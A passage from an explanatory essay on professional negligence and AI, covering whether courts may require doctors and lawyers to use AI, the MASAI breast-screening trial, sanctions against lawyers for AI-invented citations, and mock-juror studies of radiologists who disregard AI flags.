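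The radiologist example depends on the tool's quality and cost, whether or not other radiologists have it. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) links the example to *Bolitho*, since a court could criticise her if her reasons for not using the system did not withstand logical analysis. But most radiologists in public hospitals do not buy their own software. If the hospital never bought the system, a patient would do better to challenge the hospital's decision than the radiologist's work.

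The auditor's case is different because no human alternative does the same job. Suppose a company has 2 million transactions, of which 30 are fraudulent, and an auditor checks 500 at random. The chance that she picks a fraudulent one is less than 1%. Auditors have long worked from samples, usually aimed at the riskiest entries, and an expert could defend that as accepted practice. But they used samples because reading every transaction was impractical, so the defence becomes weaker once software can check them all for a few hundred pounds.

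The duty in the solicitor's example is the lightest, because she only has to raise the option, and also the easiest to prove. The Taskforce set the example in the Business and Property Courts, where the disclosure rules already require the parties to discuss technology-assisted review and to explain a decision against it, particularly when there are more than 50,000 documents. A solicitor there who never mentions such a tool has therefore failed to follow a written rule as well as her peers' usual practice.

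In other professions too, written guidance will probably matter more than surveys of AI use. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, for example, has published guidance on AI, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects such guidance to shape how courts judge professionals.

### The argument that courts will demand the machine

In 2019, Froomkin and colleagues argued that malpractice law, the branch of negligence that covers professionals, would eventually do much more than encourage doctors to use AI. Their argument runs in five steps:

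1. In some branch of diagnosis, a machine will become measurably better than doctors. It will miss less disease without raising more false alarms, or raise fewer false alarms without missing more disease, or improve on both.
2. Courts expect professionals to keep up with technology, and American courts have become less willing to excuse doctors who follow custom.
3. A doctor or hospital that goes without the better machine, and has no good excuse, will therefore risk liability for a wrong diagnosis. Insurers and hospitals will respond by making the machine compulsory.
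4. At first, a doctor and a machine working together may do best, because they make different mistakes. Courts will then expect both, unless the cost is prohibitive.
5. Once the machine does equally well alone, using it alone will be enough to meet the standard of care. A doctor who overrules it will take "a terrible malpractice risk", and her salary will be a cost that buys no extra accuracy.

Froomkin and colleagues fear that a legal duty to use AI, though meant to make patients safer, could make medicine worse. Hospitals would hire fewer specialists and train fewer new ones, and they think demand for radiologists could eventually shrink to almost nothing. But developers need expert doctors to label the scans from which new systems learn. A consistent error would also be hard to detect if nearly every diagnosis in a hospital's records came from a machine, because few or no records would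 show what happened to patients who received a different diagnosis. Froomkin and colleagues propose that courts require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis, and admit that this would be expensive.

If courts stopped penalising hospitals that don't use doctors to read scans, hospitals could replace those doctors with AI to save money, even if no court forbade doctors from doing the work. Froomkin and colleagues accept that cost might produce the same result without any pressure from malpractice law. So their proposal is more a new duty to keep employing people than a correction of existing law.

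Studies disagree about whether doctors and AI do better together than alone. Berz cites research from the Max Planck Society covering more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that combined human and AI answers were more accurate than either humans or AI alone. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The results probably differ because the Max Planck researchers combined answers that people and AI had given separately, while the doctors in the trial had to decide when to rely on GPT-4. GPT-4 is an old model, so the gap between AI alone and doctors using it might be even larger with a current one.

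The GPT-4 result suggests that the final step Froomkin and colleagues describe could come almost immediately, without a long period in which the best care needs both a doctor and AI. The same result makes it hard to sue a doctor for not using AI. If access to AI barely changes doctors' conclusions, a patient will struggle to prove that her own doctor would have reached the right diagnosis with it.

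### Why a better average may not be enough

Berz, who teaches law at Oxford, replies that courts judge what it is reasonable for a human to understand and act on, and that accuracy statistics do not settle this. She argues that doctors usually cannot know how likely an AI tool is to be wrong about a particular patient, because they cannot tell whether the patients in its training data resembled their own. She adds that they usually cannot know whether the tool is better than they are, because a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular one.

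She also objects to relying on averages at all. A tool can improve average results while doing worse for patients with rare conditions or from ethnic minorities underrepresented in its training data. A court that required the tool because of its overall score would accept harm to those patients in exchange for benefit to others.

Berz would recognise a duty to use AI when a regulator has approved the tool, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has recommended it, and doctors have enough information about its data and limits to judge when it applies. NICE assesses treatments for the National Health Service (NHS) on effectiveness and cost. Once those conditions are met, a doctor would be expected to use the tool or explain why not. The doctor could say that it was unavailable, that the patient fell outside its intended use, or that the patient refused,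 but unease about AI would not be enough.

Froomkin and colleagues therefore disagree with Berz mainly on what triggers the duty to use AI. They also allow a good excuse for not using it, and Berz also expects doctors to use a tool that a trusted body has endorsed. Froomkin and colleagues would impose the duty once the machine is proven better, and a patient's expert could present that proof in any trial. Berz would wait for a decision by an institution, which a doctor can look up before she treats anyone. Berz's version gives professionals much better notice of what courts expect, but patients could wait years for a committee to act on existing evidence. Patients can use *Bolitho* to get round the delay when the evidence is strong enough.

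Berz's point about individual skill is the weakest part of her reply. The law uses a benchmark person so that courts do not have to measure each defendant's skill, but a patient who had to prove that software was better than her own radiologist would need that measurement. A radiologist who outperforms the tool can present the evidence herself.

The point about unknown risk is stronger, though it depends on the tool. Berz cites a study in which machine-learning models for hospitals failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. She contrasts AI with medicines, which doctors can prescribe without understanding the chemistry because they know each drug has passed clear tests of safety and effect. A large randomised trial can give doctors similar confidence in an AI tool, and such a trial has now tested AI in breast screening.

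### What the MASAI trial found

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden's national breast screening programme to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. These radiologists could see the software's findings as they read.

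To count missed cancers, the researchers recorded interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. Sánchez gives the final results as rates, which work out as follows.

| For every 100,000 women screened | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 500 | 640 |
| Interval cancers | 176 | 155 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
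| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | about 200,000 | about 112,000 |

This meets Froomkin and colleagues' definition of a superior method. The AI group found a larger share of cancers, by a margin unlikely to be chance, without raising more false alarms. A hospital that still used two radiologists could no longer say that the alternative had not been properly tested.

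But the 140 additional cancers found at screening came with only 21 fewer interval cancers, and that reduction could be due to chance, since the true effect might be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the pattern as suggesting a real benefit, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez is more cautious because the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses. A defence expert could reasonably use those gaps to argue for waiting to adopt AI.

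The trial also compared two ways of organising radiologists, and in both a radiologist read every mammogram. It therefore supports a duty to use AI alongside radiologists, but not to replace them with it. It gives some support to the prediction that hospitals will need fewer radiologists. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, so most of the saving came from dropping the second radiologist.

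Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing a machine alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI working with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer, which was close enough to count as no worse. Even when the AI read alone, radiologists discussed each mammogram it flagged before anyone recalled the woman for more tests. The result suggests that software could replace the two radiologists who first read each mammogram, but it does not show that a hospital could safely do without radiologists.

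Berz's condition of institutional support is harder to meet than her demand for evidence. The European experts wrote that MASAI confirms the role of AI in the "future" of screening, which is weaker than saying that hospitals must use it now.

### From a few hospitals to nearly all of them

Suppose a country has 100 hospitals that screen for breast cancer. At one without AI, two careful radiologists miss a tumour that AI software would have flagged, and the woman sues. The strength of her case depends on how many other hospitals had the software when the radiologists read her mammogram.

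| Hospitals with the tool | Bolam test, with the *Bolitho* check | US state that follows custom | Court that follows *Helling* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 | Very probably no breach | No breach | Breach, if the tool is cheap, safe and proven |
| 50 of 100 | Probably no breach | Probably no breach | Breach more likely |
| 97 of 100 | Breach, unless the hospital had a good reason | Breach likely | Breach likely |

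When four hospitals have the tool, nearly all radiologists would defend reading without it. In England, the woman could win only by showing that their reasons were illogical, which is difficult while the evidence is new. When 50 hospitals have it, she can call many respected experts who use it, but the hospital can call as many who don't. Under the Bolam test, the judge cannot simply choose the side he prefers, so the hospital probably wins even though half the profession uses the tool.

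No particular percentage changes the result. *De Freitas* shows that a very small group can be a responsible body, so the remaining three hospitals might still have a defence if they had weighed the evidence and had reasons not to use the tool, such as that nobody had tested it on patients like theirs. They would lose if their only reason was that they had never got round to buying it. What the law requires could also change abruptly. If NICE recommended the tool when 50 hospitals had it, the other 50 would have to start justifying not using it, although their equipment and staff had not changed.

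The figures also depend on which professionals the court counts. Suppose 50 of the hospitals have the software, and a radiologist at one of them turns it off because she finds it distracting. Half of all radiologists work without AI, but hardly any of those who have it choose to ignore it. The Taskforce's "comparable" professional would presumably have the same equipment, so this radiologist could be careless while a colleague at a hospital without the software is not.

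Custom can also discourage adoption. A hospital can avoid blame by waiting as long as enough others wait, but it can be blamed for any new kind of mistake if it adopts AI early. The Bolam test reduces this problem by also protecting early users, provided that a responsible body supports them. AI use in breast screening is past the earliest stage. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and a Danish study found a similar rise after the country's screening programme introduced AI. Neither study was a randomised trial, but a claimant can use both to show that competent radiologists already use AI.

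### Cost, access and refusal

MASAI suggests that cost is a poor excuse for not using AI in countries where two radiologists read every mammogram. Suppose a reading costs £5 and the software costs £3 per woman. For 100,000 women, a hospital would pay £300,000 for the software and save about £440,000 on readings. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, there is no second reading to save. In a study in South Korea, where single reading is normal, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without. At £3 per woman, each extra cancer found would cost about £4,300, which is modest for a cancer programme but is new spending.

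The burden of adopting an AI tool includes more than the price of the software. Berz notes that the NHS lists 29 steps for introducing an AI tool, 20 of them legally required, and a hospital must also train staff and connect the tool to its other systems. A large hospital can spread that work over many patients, but a small one may not be able to. Courts can allow for this by asking what a reasonable hospital with similar resources would have done, though they should not indefinitely accept lack of money as an excuse for not adopting a tool that saves money.

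Unequal access to AI will probably produce some of the hardest cases. The law firm DAC Beachcroft considers it an open question how a standard that includes AI will develop when professionals' resources and support differ so much. If courts apply one standard to everyone, they may find a rural clinic careless for lacking equipment it could not afford. If they revive something like the locality rule, patients in poorer areas will be entitled to a lower standard of care. *Marriott* suggests a compromise, in which a doctor is not careless for lacking the tool but may be careless for failing to refer a patient who clearly needs it. That would work for a puzzling scan in a patient with symptoms, but not for routine screening, where every woman would need a referral.

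A doctor is not careless for leaving out AI if the patient has made an informed decision to refuse it. An adult patient can refuse treatment for any reason, and since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) British doctors have had to tell patients about the risks that would matter to them. If a woman asks that only humans read her scans, her hospital should explain what AI adds and then arrange two radiologists if it can. A solicitor is likewise not careless for leaving out AI document review if the client rejects it after proper advice.

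Berz argues that doctors could also have to tell patients about the risk if they know an AI tool is less reliable for a group to which the patient belongs. It is less clear whether a hospital without AI must tell patients that another hospital has it. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors need only discuss alternatives that are reasonable under the Bolam test. A hospital could therefore probably stay silent about AI available elsewhere as long as a responsible body of doctors still regarded reading without AI as adequate.

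### No court has yet ruled against a professional

No court appears to have found a professional negligent for not using AI. According to the Law Gazette, the Taskforce observed when it published its statement that English courts did not seem to have applied negligence law even to harm caused by AI failures. The three examples, the five-step argument and Berz's reply are therefore still predictions.

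The first claimant to get past the Bolam test will still have to prove causation, which Clyde & Co warns may be difficult. The claimant must show a likelihood of more than 50% that the tool would have made a difference. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its highest score to only 45.0% of interval cancers, and a newer version gave it to 44.5%. A woman whose cancer went unnoticed at screening would therefore lose if she relied on these general figures alone.

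She can get better evidence if the hospital has kept her mammogram. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, notes that the Taskforce expects experts to fill some gaps in the evidence by experiment. An expert could run the stored image through the version of the software that was on sale when the radiologists read it. Even if the score is 10, the woman must still prove that the radiologists would have recalled her had they seen it, and that earlier treatment would have improved her outcome. Few other professionals leave a record that can be tested this way. A doctor who talked to a patient for ten minutes without consulting a chatbot may have written only three lines of notes, so nobody can find out what he would have typed into it.

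## What a professional must check after using AI

Lawyers who go to court leave much better evidence of how they used AI than doctors or auditors do. A brief stays on file, the opponent has a reason to look up every case in it, and the judge can compare each quotation with the original. Courts have therefore said far more about how lawyers must check AI's work than about how the other two professions must.

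### Competence, candour and the signature

A lawyer who files a brief owes her client competence, meaning the knowledge, skill and preparation that the task needs. She also owes the court candour, so she must not mislead it even to help her client. When she signs a brief in an American federal court, she certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that she has made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". She also certifies that, to the best of her knowledge, evidence supports her factual claims and her legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it.

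Rule 11 allows for circumstances such as an urgent deadline, but an honest belief does not excuse a breach, just as it did not excuse the defendant in Vaughan v. Menlove, whose haystack caught fire. A judge can punish a breach even if nobody lost money. Rulings on court filings are good evidence of what competent lawyers check, but they do not determine what a client can recover, because a client who sues for negligence has to prove a loss.

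The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata claimed that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. One of his lawyers asked ChatGPT for helpful cases, and another signed the brief without looking up the cases, several of which ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers could not find them, Mata's lawyers filed what looked like the full judgments, which ChatGPT had also invented. One of the lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty for bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements.

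### What to check, and against what

The High Court's judgment in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is the fullest English statement of the duty. A homeless man had challenged a council's failure to house him while it reviewed his case. His barrister relied on a judgment called *El Gendi*, which does not exist. The reference number she gave belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that a statute "requires" councils to provide housing during a review, when its wording is only that they "may". The judges heard a second case at the same time, in which a solicitor had relied on his own client's research.

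The judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in court or to advise a client. They named the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. For a brief, this duty and ordinary good practice together require five checks.

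| What to check | Against what | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists, and its name matches its reference number | A judgments database or law report | *El Gendi* |
| Each quotation is exact | The judgment itself | Invented or altered wording |
| The case supports the point, and no later case has overruled it | The relevant passage, and a publisher's record of later cases | A real case that decided something else |
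| The statute says what the brief says, and is in force | The government's legislation database | "Requires" in place of "may" |
| The facts are right | The client's documents and the evidence in the case | An invented date or payment |

A lawyer who did only the first check would have removed *El Gendi* but left the error about the statute. Some courts explicitly require broader checks. A Pennsylvania judge's order, quoted in the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to certify that every citation "to the law or the record" is accurate.

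The lawyer who presents the work has a duty to check it, even if someone else did the research. The High Court compared relying on AI to relying on a trainee or an internet search, because the lawyer is responsible for the result in each case. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure that everyone under them complies, and warned that it would ask about those steps in future cases.

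### The rulings of 2026

American courts have since ruled out most ways for a lawyer to pass the duty to someone else. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers whose briefs cited nonexistent cases. The lawyers admitted they had not vetted citations from unlicensed brief writers, which the court called an "extraordinary confession", as Varona (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. In April, a California judge fined a lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed invented citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026). Sharing the signature doesn't protect a lawyer either. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026) describes a Kansas judge punishing several lawyers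 who had signed the same side's filings.

A lawyer also cannot blame the product. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer used CoCounsel, a research tool from a leading legal publisher. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the duties of competence and candour "apply no matter the tools attorneys use", in a passage quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on how the lawyer responds once someone notices the errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief she had drafted largely with AI and not verified, and found that she had not been forthcoming about it. The ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that the lawyers in *LNU* called their errors typing mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI was the cause. The court fined them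 $2,500 each and barred them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill, both courts said honesty would probably, or might, have led to a lighter penalty.

The financial penalty is often the smaller part of the punishment. In a Mississippi fee dispute in June, the judge removed all four lawyers after both sides filed invented citations. She barred two of them from appearing in her district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. The largest financial penalty so far in an American case involving a lawyer is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers there had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, which the judge called a cover-up.

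Damien Charlotin, a researcher based in Paris, keeps the best count of these decisions in a public database. In late December 2025 the database held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill found that it held 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Most of the American decisions involve people without a lawyer, but those involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

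Of the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer, the database marks only 116 as leading to a professional sanction. Others record just a warning, so those figures are not a count of punished lawyers, though people often misread them as one. The figures also cannot show how often lawyers make these mistakes, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were correct or how many invented cases went unnoticed.

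### Promises to check

Professional bodies have mostly applied their old rules to AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, interprets the model ethics rules on which most states base their own. As the law firm Foley & Lardner explains, it requires lawyers to have a "reasonable understanding" of the AI they use, or to consult someone who does. It also requires managers to set clear policies on AI use. Under the opinion, the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend" on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer using AI to summarize many contracts may not need to read every contract if she has already tested the tool on some of them and found its summaries accurate.

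Courts disagree about whether lawyers should also have to declare that they used AI or that they checked its output. Federal courts in northern Texas require a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. New South Wales requires lawyers who use AI for written submissions to verify in the document that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that one American state changed its court rules in 2026 so that filings must include verification that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use and decided against it.

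The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, also decided against a general declaration of AI use. Its final report came out at the end of October 2026, after a consultation that began in February. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in arguments or statements of case, or name the tool, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. They would remain responsible for accuracy under their existing professional duties. The Council wants the committee that writes civil court rules to issue a practice direction that brings together the existing law on checking and sanctions. It also rejected requiring parties to ask permission to use AI, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026). The committee has yet to turn these recommendations into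 rules.

In its February consultation, the Civil Justice Council worried that AI would soon be so built into legal software that nobody could say when a lawyer had used it. It also thought that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. A signed certificate doesn't guarantee that the lawyer checked the work. The Daily Journal reports that California's bar has charged a lawyer with citing a nonexistent case and falsely certifying that he had verified it.

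Witness statements are harder to check because no database records what a witness remembers. If AI rewrites "I think the car was blue" as "the car was blue", a lawyer may have nothing to check it against. The Council therefore recommends that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). Expert witnesses could still use AI for substance, but they would have to disclose enough for the other side to test their evidence. The Council cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20% of whom had used AI in that role.

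### The competent solicitor or another test

Flenley (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and lawyers' negligence*, considers a question raised by the legal scholar Philip Morgan. When a client sues over bad legal work done by AI, should the court judge the work by the standard of a reasonably competent human solicitor, or apply a different test because no human produced it?

The argument for the human standard is that the client paid for a solicitor's service, and the solicitor may choose how to produce it. Recent rulings tend to support this view. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a federal court wrote that a lawyer's duty "remains unchanged" whether or not he uses AI. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell report in *The evolving standard* that a British tax tribunal held in *Elden v HMRC* (2026) that the human who relies on AI "bears the responsibility for the accuracy". Courts also know how to apply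 this standard, because experts can describe what a competent solicitor would have written.

The case for another test is that negligence law judges what people do. A solicitor who has AI draft a document chooses the tool, instructs it and reviews the result, so a court could ask only whether she did those things competently. The law firm Cripps points out in *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI?* (2026) that the software itself cannot be careless in law because it has no legal personality. On this view, the evidence would cover matters that Vandercruyssen and Drawbell list, such as whether she investigated, understood and tested the tool. A more radical version, a machine benchmark, would compare the tool's output with that of other AI systems.

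The human standard and the test of supervision usually give the same result. A solicitor who sends out a document citing an invented case fails both, because no competent solicitor would invent one and no competent reviewer would miss it. The results can differ when the review was careful but the draft was still bad. Suppose AI drafts a 60-page lease, and one cross-reference on page 40 points to the wrong clause, so the landlord can never raise the rent. The solicitor read every page carefully and missed it, as many careful readers would. If a competent solicitor drafting the lease herself would not have made that mistake, the landlord wins under the human standard and loses under the test of supervision. If the solicitor never opened the lease, but its only flaw is one that a competent drafter could have made, the landlord loses under the human standard and wins under the test of supervision.

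The comparison with a trainee favours the human standard. If a trainee drafts the lease carelessly, the firm is liable even if his supervisor reviewed the draft well. If courts looked only at supervision when software drafts a lease, the firm could improve its legal position by replacing the trainee with software, and the landlord would lose protection because of a staffing decision he knew nothing about. The objection is that the human standard comes close to making the solicitor guarantee the software's work, including mistakes she had no realistic chance of finding. But she is paid for the lease, chose how to draft it and can insure against mistakes, so it seems fairer for her to bear that risk than for her client to bear it.

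A standard based on human ability may still protect the client too little if it compares the solicitor with one who works without AI. A solicitor who used a good tool badly could then argue that an unaided colleague would have done no better. Comparing them with a solicitor who also uses AI removes that defence, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of professional duties supports this approach.

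### What checking costs

Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a brief that cites 30 authorities without AI. With AI, the draft takes one hour, including her time giving instructions. Confirming that an authority exists takes two minutes, or one hour for all 30. Reading the passages that matter takes six minutes per authority, or three hours, and comparing the facts with the client's documents takes another two hours. The full check takes six hours, so AI saves her three hours instead of the nine it would save with no checking. If she only confirms that the authorities exist, she finishes in two hours and saves eight.

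Hand's formula can estimate when that shortcut is careless. Suppose her time is worth $300 an hour, a serious error costs everyone involved $20,000 in total, the full check catches 95% of serious errors, and the shortcut catches half.

| | Full check | Existence check only |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, including drafting | 7 | 2 |
| Expected loss if 20% of drafts contain a serious error | $200 | $2,000 |
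| Expected loss if 5% of drafts contain a serious error | $50 | $500 |

The full check takes five extra hours, which cost $1,500. When 20% of drafts contain a serious error, the check prevents $1,800 of expected loss, so skipping it is careless. But other people bear most of that loss. The lawyer's client may lose the case, her opponent may spend a day investigating a false point, and the judge loses time too. If the lawyer bears a quarter of the loss, the full check saves her only $450 and costs her $1,500.

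Fines do little to correct this. The median sum recorded against a lawyer in the American entries of Charlotin's database is $3,000. Even if courts caught every remaining error and fined her that much, the shortcut would add only $270 to her expected fines. Suspension and public embarrassment are much more likely to change her mind.

How a lawyer charges affects where the pressure to check less comes from. With a fixed fee, she earns the same amount in less time if she checks less. With an hourly fee, she can charge for checking, but Opinion 512 does not let her bill for the hours that AI saved. A client who sees a bill for one hour of drafting and six of checking may question the six hours.

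Some checks can cancel out the time AI saves. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, Sir Colin Birss, the judge who led the Civil Justice Council's work, has said that lawyers may use AI to summarise documents only "after reading the material yourself", and called it "crazy" to skip the reading. A lawyer who followed this literally would save time on writing a summary but none on reading. Reading everything is sensible for a contract that decides a case, but it would make AI review of 100,000 emails pointless.

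### Whether better AI should mean less checking

If AI becomes more accurate, Hand's formula supports checking less. If only 5% of drafts in the example contained a serious error, the full check would prevent $450 of expected loss but still cost $1,500. On these figures, the check is worthwhile only if at least about 17% of drafts contain such an error. Lawyers already rely on a reputable publisher's copy of a judgment without comparing it with the judge's original, because such copies are nearly always right. Clients also pay for unnecessary checks, and those who cannot afford the extra cost may end up without a lawyer.

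Opinion 512 ties the amount of checking to the tool and the task, so it can allow less than a full review. English practice also allows this in disclosure, the stage at which each side searches its files for relevant documents. The Civil Justice Council observed that people have to test and validate an AI search but don't then need to review every document it selects.

However, even a small error rate per citation can produce many briefs with errors. If each of 30 citations has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, about 26% of briefs will contain at least one. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 3% will. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools are probably better, but a lawyer would need to know how much better they are on her kind of question, and that could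 change if her supplier changes the underlying model.

The duty of candour is also hard to express as an acceptable rate of error. A judge who relies on an invented case may make a wrong decision that later courts follow, and neither the judge nor those courts agreed to take that risk to save the lawyer's time. Courts can also face more errors even as the error rate falls. If the rate halves while lawyers file four times as many AI-assisted briefs, the number of errors doubles.

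The strongest arguments on each side apply to different checks. Confirming that a case exists takes two minutes, and software can increasingly do it in seconds; Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. There is little reason to excuse a lawyer from such a quick check, however rare invented cases become. Reading a judgment to see whether it supports the argument takes longer, so it makes sense to read most closely the few authorities on which the case depends. A lawyer can reasonably spend less time on a well-known case that she cites for a settled rule she already knows.

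Auditors have a harder problem, because they also need to know what the AI missed. Suppose software reads a company's 2 million transactions and flags 400 as suspicious. An auditor can check each of those against invoices and bank records in 40 hours, at six minutes each. She cannot do the same for the other 1,999,600, and random samples are poor at finding rare frauds. She would learn more by hiding 50 made-up frauds in a copy of the accounts and running the software again. If it finds 48, she has some reason to rely on it, though real frauds may be harder to detect than hers. A more accurate tool would justify less checking of its individual results, but she would have to repeat the test whenever the software changed or she took on a different kind of company.

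## How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

A doctor will sometimes reject an AI system's advice because she thinks it is wrong. If her patient is then harmed, the patient's lawyer may be able to show that the AI was right. In an American malpractice trial, a jury of ordinary people usually decides whether the doctor was careless.

Few real juries have judged a doctor who disagreed with AI. Experts told Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that there are few precedents on how AI might change malpractice liability. Most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest can take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains, so researchers give invented cases to mock jurors. The results also matter for settlements, because lawyers negotiate based on the verdict they expect.

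### What the law tells jurors to do

California's standard instruction for specialists, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 502. Standard of Care for Medical Specialists* (2003), requires jurors to compare the doctor with other reasonably careful specialists. In most cases they must decide what those specialists would have done "based only on the testimony of the expert witnesses". Uncontradicted expert testimony on this point is conclusive, according to the notes to the state's *CACI No. 219. Expert Witness Testimony*. Under the instruction reproduced in Forms Workflow's *Success Not Required* (2003), a doctor's error is not necessarily negligent if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

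These instructions are hard to follow when jurors already know how the case ended. Leonard Berlin, an American radiologist, wrote that once lay jurors can see an abnormality on an image, it is not easy to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes him to explain hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more obvious than it was. If AI flagged the abnormality at the time, jurors have one more reason to think the radiologist should have seen it.

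### Two missed diagnoses

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues measured the effect of such a flag in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. They gave 1,334 US adults a short written description of a case. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, which led to irreversible damage. The other 682 read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer and whose patient died. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

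The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for each.

| What participants read about AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
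| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct AI flag raised the share of participants siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 for the cancer, compared with the version without AI. When AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, it helped her little, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Participants therefore did not consistently judge her by the AI's performance, since that standard would have excused her when the AI made the same mistake.

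Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* calls the increase an "AI penalty", but part of it may be legally justified, because a radiologist who dismisses a flag has been warned, as Menlove was about his haystack. The vignettes can't distinguish jurors who blame the radiologist for ignoring a warning from jurors who think she should have seen whatever the software saw. Adding a vignette in which the software read the scan only after the patient sued would help separate the two, because that radiologist would have had no warning.

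Telling people about error rates made a large difference in the bleed case. In the cancer case, with about 136 people in each group, the differences of 6 to 7 points could easily be due to chance. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes.

That explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure. If only 1% of the scans that AI clears are abnormal, a juror could infer that this bleed was unusually hard to see. The 50% figure arguably helped the radiologist more than it should have, because when half of the flagged scans show a bleed, a flag is a strong reason to look again before anyone gives the patient a drug that could make bleeding worse. Under Hand's formula, a few more minutes with the scan would be a small burden compared with the expected harm.

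### Reading the scan twice

The same group then tested whether a radiologist could reduce the penalty by first reading the scan without AI. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people read about the missed brain bleed, which AI had again flagged correctly. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it without AI and then again with the flag. In both versions, she found no bleed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse.

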